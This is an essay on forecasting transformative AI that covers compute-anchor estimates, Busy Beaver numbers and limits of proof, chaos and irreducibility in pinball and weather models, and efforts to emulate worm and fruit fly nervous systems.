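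A rate of 60 can't replace the 3.0, because combined with Epoch's growth in raw computing, it would have covered the twelve orders of magnitude by 2025, when nobody had transformative AI. Either the requirement is higher than Alexander assumes, or the computing needed to repeat an old result falls much faster than the computing needed to produce a new one. Cotra's model depends on the computing needed for a new result, which nobody can measure for a system that doesn't exist.

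It is also hard to identify which discoveries produced the gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts, a technique that uses only part of a network for each input, with a two- or threefold improvement. It credits five other well-known changes with a combined improvement of less than 1.5 times. In 2021, Yudkowsky used mixture-of-experts as an example of a small change in method that could overturn Cotra's calculation, although he did not expect the technique to succeed. It did, but a two- or threefold gain is about one year's progress at Epoch's rate.

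### Anchors or knowledge

Alexander thinks the anchors made little difference. He writes that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. That is true of the weighted average, but only one amount of computation will be needed, and averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what it is. The medians for short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, a gap that would take nearly 13 years to cross at the assumed growth rate and about 7 at the observed one. An error of that size in the anchor would matter as much as the error in the growth rate.

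He also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon measures how much experience a model needs before each piece of feedback in training, not how long a task it can complete. She explicitly allowed for models that learn from short examples and then manage longer tasks. If anything, the success of systems that learned largely by predicting the next word suggests that short-horizon training is less limited than she feared.

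The largest error identifiable so far was therefore in the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph. He was also right about the direction of the error, since methods improved faster than the report assumed. Alexander credits him with arguing that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, though that remains to be seen.

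But Yudkowsky expected the error to take a form that the model couldn't represent, and so far it hasn't. Alexander sees no change of method up to 2026 large enough to make effective compute a useless measure. He considers letting models compute for longer before they answer, which became important around 2024, a real change but not a large enough one. Replacing the numbers in the existing model alone brought its date close to those of many current forecasters. This supports Cotra's framework, and also a limited form of forecasting that Popper's argument leaves open. People may be able to estimate how fast a field will improve without knowing what it will discover, at least while its methods stay broadly the same.

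They might have noticed the problem earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out how little work had gone into the algorithmic forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, expected faster progress. He also criticised the model for giving important rates a single value instead of a range. A range would have given more probability to early dates, although nobody could have known from it that those dates were right.

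Underestimating the speed of progress makes a median forecast too late, but an upper bound remains valid even if it is later than necessary. The retrospective therefore weakens Cotra's central estimate more than Karnofsky's interpretation of it as a bound.

Yudkowsky's remaining factor, the computing needed at a given level of knowledge, is still untested. Alexander says the corrected model agrees with current opinion, but this compares one forecast with others, and they could all be wrong. The requirement could be 10^31 FLOP or 10^38, and a good record of forecasting growth rates would not show which.

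The forecast has not resolved, since as of October 2026 nobody has built transformative AI and the report's median date is still about 26 years away. Alexander judges a date in the 2050s implausible, but he is discussing AGI. Cotra forecast AI that raises world economic growth to about 30% a year, and the two could arrive years apart.

The anchors can be tested before 2052 if effective compute keeps growing at Epoch's rate. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it would have passed the Lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 around 2025, which counts somewhat against that anchor. It would pass the short-horizon median around 2028, the long-horizon median around 2035 and the Evolution median around 2037. Each date that passes without transformative AI should make it more likely that a higher anchor is right or that compute was not the bottleneck.

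## Small programs and chaotic systems

Cotra's Genome anchor used the length of the human genome to help estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine. In general, though, the length of a program gives almost no information about how much computing it takes to run. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced a game in which a very short program can take an enormous amount of computing to run.

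### The Busy Beaver

The game uses Turing machines, a very simple model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule either stops the machine or specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine with five states and two symbols has ten rules. Each rule has 21 possible settings (2 × 2 × 5 combinations of symbol, direction and next state, plus stopping), so there are 21^10, or about 17 trillion, such machines. Specifying one of them takes 44 bits, less than six characters of ordinary text.

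Every machine starts on a tape of zeros. Some eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states takes before stopping.

| States | Bits to specify a machine | Busy Beaver number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 |
| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 56 | unknown, but more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) |

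In the last row, 10↑↑*k* means a tower of *k* tens, each one the exponent of the ten below it. So 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) estimates that printing it would take a stack of paper a thousand feet high. The six-state bound is the value of the last of three towers. The first has eight tens, and each of the others has as many tens as the value of the tower before it. A contributor known as mxdys found the machine behind this bound in June 2025, and bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page kept by an online group of mostly amateur researchers, still listed it as the record in October 2026.

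The same group settled the five-state value in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. After excluding duplicates and rules that a machine never uses, the group had 181,385,789 machines to check. Programs sorted nearly all of them into those that stop and those that don't, but thirteen needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it falls into an endless loop, so nobody could have found the loop by simulating the machine one step at a time.

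No program can calculate *S*(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, anyone could test whether a machine ever stops by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that would run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all machines.

The genome's length can't limit how much computing a brain needs, because twelve extra bits can turn a program that a laptop can finish into one that no physical computer could. But a Busy Beaver takes the most steps of any machine its size that eventually stops, so it is a poor guide to how much computing a brain needs, which people can estimate by observing brains.

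Experts have also misjudged how hard busy beaver numbers are to find. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, although he had the right number. Both men knew the methods of their time well and judged the difficulty by them.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value. The prediction is partly a joke about earlier ones, but it also rests on a six-state machine called Antihydra, which generates a sequence that starts at 8. If a number is even, the next is one and a half times as large. If it is odd, the next is three times the number, minus one, divided by two. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, and the machine stops only if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.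 If odd and even numbers came up like coin tosses, the chance of this would be below one in 10^224,000,000, yet nobody can prove that it won't happen. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a question about a similar sequence that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades, so a proof may be out of reach even though the estimate is extremely secure.

### Why large lower bounds on length have no proof

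Some slightly larger machines encode famous problems. One with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops only if it finds one. Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms like these can't be used to prove their own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, nobody can use it to prove the value of *S*(748), since that would settle whether the machine stops. For Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms about whole numbers, bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports a machine with 372 states whose behaviour the axioms can't settle.

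In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved a similar limit for description length. It applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list) that can represent the steps of a computer program. For each such system there is a constant *L* such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string of bits, that its description length is greater than *L*.

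To see why, suppose the system could prove that some string has a description length of more than a million bits. A program could go through all the system's proofs in order until it found such a proof, then print the string. The program would have to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits in all. It would be a 10,000-bit description of a string that supposedly has no description under a million bits. The system could also prove that the program prints this string, so it would contradict itself.

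Strings with no short description are nevertheless very common. There are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one in a million million-bit strings have a description that short. Someone who records a million coin tosses can be almost certain that no program more than 20 bits shorter will reproduce them, but she can't prove it for her string from any set of axioms whose *L* is below 999,980.

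A mathematician can prove an upper bound on a string's description length by example. To show that 5,000 bits are enough, she only has to produce a program of that length and run it. A large lower bound has no proof, even when it is true, so someone who believes that the shortest description of a particular brain is enormous may have good evidence but shouldn't expect a theorem. This limit applies only to length, and mathematicians can sometimes prove a minimum number of steps for a task, as with sorting by comparisons.

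A machine's behaviour can have a short description even when nobody knows how to build the machine. Suppose somebody wrote a test of human-level cognition that a computer could run in a limited time. A second program could try every possible program in order and stop at the first one that passes. If any program can pass, this search would find one, so the shortest description of such a machine is at most slightly longer than the test. But nobody has such a test, and the search would take far too long to run.

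John von Neumann suggested in a lecture at the 1948 Hixon Symposium that some of the brain's functions may have no short description. His example was seeing that two shapes are alike. A definition of a triangle has to allow for curved sides and incomplete outlines, and a general definition of visual likeness would have to cover every other shape as well. He thought such a definition might be longer than a description of the brain circuits that recognize it, in which case the simplest description of the function would be the wiring itself.

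The genome is evidence against von Neumann's conjecture if "wiring" means a list of every connection, because the rules that grow a visual system are much shorter than that list. The compressed networks that Shuvaev and colleagues built to recognise handwritten digits are also evidence against it. But von Neumann seems to have been right that looking for a verbal definition is a mistake. Nobody has defined a handwritten 7 in words, and programs that recognise one reliably are usually trained networks. His conjecture is also easier to refute than to prove. A shorter program would refute it for a given function, but if the wiring takes more than *L* bits to describe, Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that nothing shorter exists.

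### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through every step. He studied rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a rule is a list of eight bits, and there are 256 rules. Some of them produce patterns that look random, and one, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes in nature explain why people find complex systems so hard to model.

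In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that people rarely need every detail. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a rule that predicts the blocks without following the cells inside them. For rule 146, whose patterns look random, they used blocks of three cells and gave a block the value 1 only if all its cells were 1. These blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. A run of seven blocks with the value 1 therefore shrinks to five, three, one and then nothing, which anyone can predict without simulating rule 146.

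They found groupings for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these groupings keep almost nothing of interest. Rule 110 is the only rule they knew to be irreducible, and the simple prediction they found for it is that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. They found no grouping for the other 16 rules and couldn't say whether a larger search would have succeeded. Their results show that a system without shortcuts can have predictable features, but whether those are the features somebody cares about depends on the system.

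If the brain is irreducible, nobody can predict everything a person will do faster than by simulating the brain step by step. An exact emulation would then take a lot of computation, since it could not use many fewer operations than the brain does. A computer could still carry out all the steps, and irreducibility would not prevent a different kind of machine from matching human abilities.

### Ten bounces of a pinball

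A chaotic system is hard to predict even when its rules are simple and quick to calculate, because small errors in the starting position grow until the prediction is useless. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an analysis for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how these errors grow for a frictionless ball that bounces between three round discs. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps *L* between them are 5 centimetres.

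Consider two balls on parallel paths separated by a tiny distance *d*. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The two directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, and reflection doubles the difference. By the time the balls have crossed a gap of length *L*, the distance between them is at least

*d* × 2*L*/*R* = 5*d*.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error of one nanometre, the width of a few atoms, becomes 5 nanometres after one bounce, about 3 micrometres after five and 9.8 millimetres after ten. That is half the radius of a disc, so the next bounce is largely unpredictable. Reducing the initial error to the size of a single atom adds only one or two predictable bounces. Predicting twenty bounces to within a centimetre would require knowing the starting position to about 10^-16 metres,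 which is smaller than a proton. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a ball to have such an exact position and a usefully exact speed at once.

More computing power doesn't help predict the path of a real bouncing ball. Each extra bounce requires about 0.7 more decimal digits in the starting position. A laptop could follow a hundred bounces of an imaginary ball whose position it had exactly, but for a real ball the necessary digits don't exist to be measured. The Busy Beaver presents the opposite problem, because we know its starting state exactly but can't run all the steps.

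Heninger concludes that chaos limits skill, however intelligent the player. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, objects that an idealised table without a player can't show where that limit is. The objection seems right, and Heninger's own description of good players supports it. They catch the ball with a flipper, stop it and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them. This removes the accumulated error, so they don't have to predict a long series of bounces. Chaos limits what they can do while the ball is between the discs, but they can score well without sending it there.

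People are partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic processes at every scale from molecules to societies, so some things about a person are predictable far ahead and others probably are not. Even a very good emulation of someone's brain would probably soon have different thoughts from the original. But the original would also have had different thoughts if a few molecules had started elsewhere, so the divergence alone doesn't show that the emulation is bad.

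Chaos would be an obstacle to AGI only if cognition depended on the exact course of a chaotic process. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a related essay on chaos, one commenter doubts that it does. The commenter argues that if a brain can learn rocket engineering, there should be an understandable reason why its method works, and that chaos has no predictable benefit beyond what a random number generator could supply. The brain's parts may still behave so unlike digital bits that a computer would need a great deal of computation to imitate them, as it would to imitate a quantum computer. Supporting that claim would require evidence of a particular process in the brain that is useful for thinking and takes a great deal of computation to replace.

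### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that complexity rules out AGI altogether. They made the argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and kept its core in the second edition (2025). A contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best technical book arguing against imminent, catastrophic AI and chose this one.

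Their argument has four main steps:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and no such model of a complex system is possible.
4. AGI is therefore impossible.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems, including language, are non-ergodic, so that averaging over space and time loses information, and non-Markovian, so that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. They argue that data from such systems don't follow a distribution that a model could learn, and that the errors of any approximation grow exponentially. They concede that mathematicians will invent new kinds of models, but in the University at Buffalo's *New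 book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus.

The computer scientist William Rapaport, Smith's colleague at Buffalo, objects to nearly every step. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he points out that "cannot" may mean either that nobody knows a method or that no method can exist. Turing proved that no method can exist for the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility, but they support it by examining known methods and citing physicists, such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that better ones would come. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

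This objection succeeds. The claim that no machine can have human-level intelligence sets an infinite lower bound on the difficulty, and no survey of methods, however thorough, can establish that. Rapaport (2022) adds in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. But the absence of an impossibility proof doesn't show that AGI is feasible or that anyone will build it soon.

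Rapaport also rejects the second step. He argues that AGI requires matching human behaviour but not emulating the brain. The machine doesn't have to match any particular person either, because it only has to fall within the range of human abilities. People misunderstand puns, crash cars and act on incomplete knowledge, so a machine that sometimes does the same could still have human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport would compare its accidents with those of human drivers.

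He is less convincing on the claim about exponential errors, which he reads as suggesting that a complete model would belong to the class of problems with no known fast method. Errors in pinball grow exponentially, yet each bounce remains easy to calculate. A better reply is that exponential growth matters only when nothing corrects the error. A driver repeatedly looks at the road and adjusts her steering instead of calculating the whole journey in advance, much as the pinball player catches the ball before aiming it.

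### One trajectory or a typical one

Weather is a good test of the third step because the atmosphere is chaotic and turbulent, and Landgrebe and Smith count turbulence among the simplest complex systems. Forecasters have long predicted the weather by solving the equations for moving air. Newer models instead learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running such a model operationally in February 2025 and added a version that produces many alternative forecasts in July. The centre reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based forecasts on some measures. The main American weather agency introduced learned global models in December 2025.

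Chaos still limits these models, and forecasts of a particular day's weather still lose most of their value after about two weeks. After that, a model can still produce weather that could have happened, but this requires a different kind of training. Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns that are far apart. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast half a storm over each town, which never happens. A model trained to produce typical outcomes will forecast a whole storm over one town half the time and over the other town the rest of the time. Each forecast may put the storm in the wrong place, but all of them look like real weather, and together they give the right odds.

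Emulating one person's future exactly would be like predicting the storm's path months ahead. Building an AGI is more like producing a realistic storm, because a machine that designs a good bridge doesn't have to design the same one a particular engineer would have. Computer programs can be chaotic too. Rounding errors vary with the order in which parallel hardware adds numbers, and *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* describes how these errors grow through the chaotic dynamics of a neural network until the output changes. So a program may give two different answers to the same question, and both may be good.

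The weather models are a counterexample to the claim that nobody can usefully model a complex system, but they had advantages that a model of cognition may lack. Forecasters have measured the atmosphere for decades, and they used known physics to turn scattered measurements into the complete maps used to train the models. Nobody has comparable records of what happens inside a thinking brain, so a builder would have to learn mainly from what people do. A weather model can also succeed by producing any realistic storm, whereas a proof with one false step is invalid even if it looks like the work of a mathematician. A machine that reasons for a long time has to notice and correct its mistakes, and the weather models provide no evidence about how hard it is to build a machine that can do this.

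## A worm with 302 neurons

Researchers who want to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans* have had a map of its nervous system since 1986, but they have few measurements of that system at work, whereas weather forecasters could train their models on decades of atmospheric measurements. The worm is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. It crawls, reverses, searches for food, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it has encountered alongside something harmful. Nobody has built a simulation that reproduces all this behaviour from the wiring, and the worm has become the standard example of a small system that is hard to model.

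The map, or connectome, took fifteen years to make. The biologist John White and his colleagues traced neurons with coloured pens through printed electron microscope images because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that acts on the next, and about 600 gap junctions, which pass electric current directly between cells. The images came from several worms, so the map doesn't describe any single animal, and it had a large gap in the nerve cord. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), which discusses that gap, describes wiring diagrams as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

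### What the wiring leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. To simulate the network, a programmer also needs to know whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell, how strongly, and how fast. Biologists can guess some of this from the genes a cell uses, but the guesses can be wrong. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron called AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical but excites AIY because it also releases another.

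The programmer also needs to know how each cell responds to its inputs. Some worm neurons fire all-or-none pulses, but most are thought to signal with smoothly varying voltages. The response depends on the cell's ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through its membrane. To measure it precisely, a biologist has to cut open an immobilised worm and attach an electrode to one cell, or at most a few, so biologists haven't measured most of the worm's neurons this way.

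Worm neurons also send signals outside the wiring by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a matching receptor. Biologists have identified 461 matching pairs of peptide and receptor. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in up to half their synaptic connections. Since both worms still behave normally, much of this detail may not matter, but nobody knows which parts a simulation can leave out.

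### Measuring the signals directly

Randi and colleagues measured what happens in the rest of the worm's head when a single neuron becomes active. They bred worms whose neurons contained one protein that let the researchers activate a cell with light and another that glowed when the cell was active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and recorded the others, in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them (6%), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

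They then compared these responses with the predictions of a simulation built from the connectome. The simulation took the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign from gene activity, and it used common assumptions about timing. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the simulation did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The fit was still poor after the researchers chose the best possible strength and sign for every wired connection, so errors in strength and sign can't explain the whole failure.

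Neuropeptides explain some of the rest. The researchers repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the usual way, and the predictions fitted these worms somewhat better. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all weak. When the researchers activated it in normal worms, three types of neuron responded strongly, although they weren't expected to. In the mutants, their responses were weak or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in less than a second.

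The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the connectome did, whether the connectome was used alone or in the simulation. This is good evidence that measurements can supply information the anatomy lacks. But the researchers had immobilised the worms, and the added genes made them sluggish. Activating one neuron at a time also doesn't show how several signals combine. The researchers found many directly wired pairs with no measurable response, and that finding doesn't depend on any simulation, though wrong assumptions could account for some of the simulation's errors.

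### Models of the worm

OpenWorm, an international collaboration that began in 2011, made the best-known attempt to simulate the whole animal. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, describe its aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The project combined simulated neurons with a simulated body moving through fluid. Its members lacked measurements for many ion channels, so they borrowed values from other species. The simulated neurons drive the muscles but receive no feedback from the body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated worm can crawl in a basic way but can't yet follow smells, seek out its preferred temperature or learn.

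*Dynamic Worm* (Kim and Shlizerman, 2018) describes a different model that includes feedback from the surroundings. The model crawled or turned coherently only when the researchers stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and the interneurons that connect them to the rest of the network.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, built on OpenWorm and added full feedback between brain, body and surroundings. It simulates 136 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The developers checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings and assigned values to the rest according to their function. A program then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the simulated neurons resembled those recorded in real worms. The typical error was about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 (a mean squared error of 0.076). The simulated worm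 zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But the model reproduces only this one behaviour, with fewer than half the worm's neurons, and because a program fitted the synapses, the result doesn't show that the behaviour follows from the wiring.

Other researchers have narrowed the task. In 2024 Simeon and colleagues ignored the wiring and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. For one type of network, doubling the data divided the error by 1.57, which implies that accurate predictions over about two minutes would need recordings from about 8,400 worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only a core set of neurons involved in forward and backward crawling. It stimulates each simulated neuron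 in turn and compares the responses with those Randi and colleagues had measured. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state that favours crawling forward.

### Missing measurements or a hard problem

A common reply is that the worm may not be especially hard to simulate, and that attempts have failed for lack of money and measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating the brain of any species. OpenWorm has relied on a community of contributors, and its long-time leader, Stephen Larson, has called for a dedicated institute. When the project began, biologists had been able to control worm neurons with light for only six years. Even now, the best recordings cover only about half of a worm's neurons at once. An ordinary home computer can run these simulations, so computing power isn't the obstacle.

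The signal atlas supports this reply. It predicts spontaneous activity better than the connectome does, and it required at most 75 hours of recordings of normal worms. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours. That is a lot for one laboratory, but a well-funded institute could do it. If such a project collected the data and still failed, that would be much better evidence of intrinsic difficulty than the delay so far.

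Making those measurements is nevertheless part of the work of building a copy. Anyone who estimated that work in 1986 from the number of neurons or the finished map would have been far too optimistic. The delay doesn't show that a description of the worm must be long or that a simulation must need a lot of computation. It was also a delay in copying the worm's mechanism, which may be much harder than matching its behaviour. A programmer could get a simulated worm to find food with a rule as simple as turning more often when the smell gets weaker.

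### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm, yet some simulations based on its wiring have done surprisingly well. In 2024 researchers published the connectome of a whole adult fly brain, and Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from it. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses determines the strength of each connection, and the chemical a neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. Shiu and colleagues had adjusted only the strength per synapse, so that sugar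 would activate the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube.

In early March 2026 a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly with a simulated brain. Carboncopies, which has called for agreed standards for such claims, says the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

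The simulated brain had no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could have controlled the body without one. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) explains that the company connected the brain to an existing model of the body through a few neurons chosen by hand, so something other than the mapped wiring had to turn the brain's commands into leg movements. The demonstration showed that a simulated brain can send commands to a virtual body, which falls far short of copying a fly.

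Even a realistic walk wouldn't show that a simulated brain is the right one. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body through artificial networks, which they trained to imitate the way real flies walk. The hybrid walked, although worms have no legs. The paper's reviewers accepted its warning but wanted stronger tests. One suggested replacing the worm's network with a random one. Another pointed out that worm circuits can produce rhythms, which the trained networks might have actually used.

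Newer maps, one of a female fly and one of a male, include the nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the male map as the largest brain map to date. Minnick and colleagues simulated the female's brain and cord with Shiu's values unchanged. They first tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew, and counted a success only if the pathway worked with the real wiring and failed when they shuffled the connections. Seven pathways fully met their criteria. One was the response to sugar, which is weaker evidence than the others, including escape and grooming, because Shiu had set the synapse strength to produce it.

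Pathways mostly worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input synapses. One failure involved the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump. It couldn't activate the motor neuron for the jump because the map omits the gap junctions that also link the two in a real fly. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand for the missing junctions, the pathway worked.

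They then put the network in a virtual body and let it search for 32 sources of odour. A hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the odour on its left and right. The simulated brain supplied one number, the valence, which determined whether the fly turned towards the odour or away, and how sharply. With the measured wiring, the fly reached 95% of the sources. It reached far fewer after the researchers shuffled the wiring or removed the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells. They concluded that navigation needs the measured wiring.

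Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment, and then repeated it with the valence fixed at the same value for every network.

| Network | Sources reached, Minnick and colleagues | Sources reached, Muñoz Arias | Same rebuild, valence fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | – |

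When all the networks were given the same valence, the damaged ones navigated as well as the intact one. With the odour rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. The navigation came from the hand-written rule, and the wiring mattered only because it produced a suitable valence. The rebuild reached fewer sources than the original and missed an accuracy standard that Muñoz Arias had set in advance. But Minnick and colleagues had seen the same effect in a smaller test, where fixing the valence let flies without a mushroom body reach every source. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

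Muñoz Arias also tested both the female and the male map in virtual bodies. Sugar made the flies extend the proboscis in every run, and when something pushed a leg joint, the wiring activated the muscles that resist the push. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 trials that varied the artificial muscles and motors. However, neither fly could stand on its six legs without tipping over, and they stayed upright in the air only with a separate controller that other researchers had trained.

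The circuits for a single leg produced a stepping rhythm only after he replaced the spiking neurons with units whose activity varies smoothly. The same wiring therefore gave different results depending on how its cells behaved, which the map doesn't record. Although the fly's wiring hasn't yet yielded a whole fly, it has yielded reflexes and some commands, which is more than the worm's wiring has. This may be because the worm relies more on peptides and smoothly varying voltages. If so, the number of neurons is a poor guide to how hard an animal is to model.

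### What a larger brain would cost

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in all, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses budgets of $1 billion for the mouse and $100 billion for the human as thresholds, which would require prices of about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. It projects a price near $1 by 2030.

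Most of the cost of a connectome has come from checking the automated tracing. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing would add $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say that better software has since cut the cost of checking to about the cost of imaging, at least for small pieces of brain. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to $400–600 million. The cost of a connectome therefore depends heavily on progress in AI, which is hard to forecast.

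These figures cover only the map. Researchers can image a dead brain slowly, but they have to record a living one while it works, and the largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that a faithful copy of a brain with fewer than a million neurons might be possible within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. For a mouse or a person, researchers would have to infer how most cells behave from what they look like. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn how to do this in worms, fish and flies, where they can check the answers. Until somebody succeeds, we can't estimate the cost of a human emulation from the cost of a human connectome.

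### Imitating a single neuron

The difficulty also depends on how complicated each neuron is. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this by seeing how large an artificial network had to be to imitate one neuron. They trained networks to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of a rat cortical neuron from the signals arriving at its synapses, and found that they needed five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor, NMDA, from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer was enough.

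NMDA receptors let in more current when the membrane around them is already active, so the combined effect of signals that reach the same branch together can exceed the sum of their separate effects. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) applied the same test to models of human cells. Networks of equal size imitated the human cells less accurately than they imitated the rat cells, which the authors attribute to the human cells' larger, more complex branches and steeper NMDA response.

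If a network reproduces everything a cell sends out, the network's computation is an upper bound on what the cell's useful work requires, as long as the detailed simulation is accurate. The useful work could take far less. Calculating the exact voltage in a transistor as it switches takes a great deal of arithmetic, but the rest of the chip uses only whether the transistor ends up on or off.

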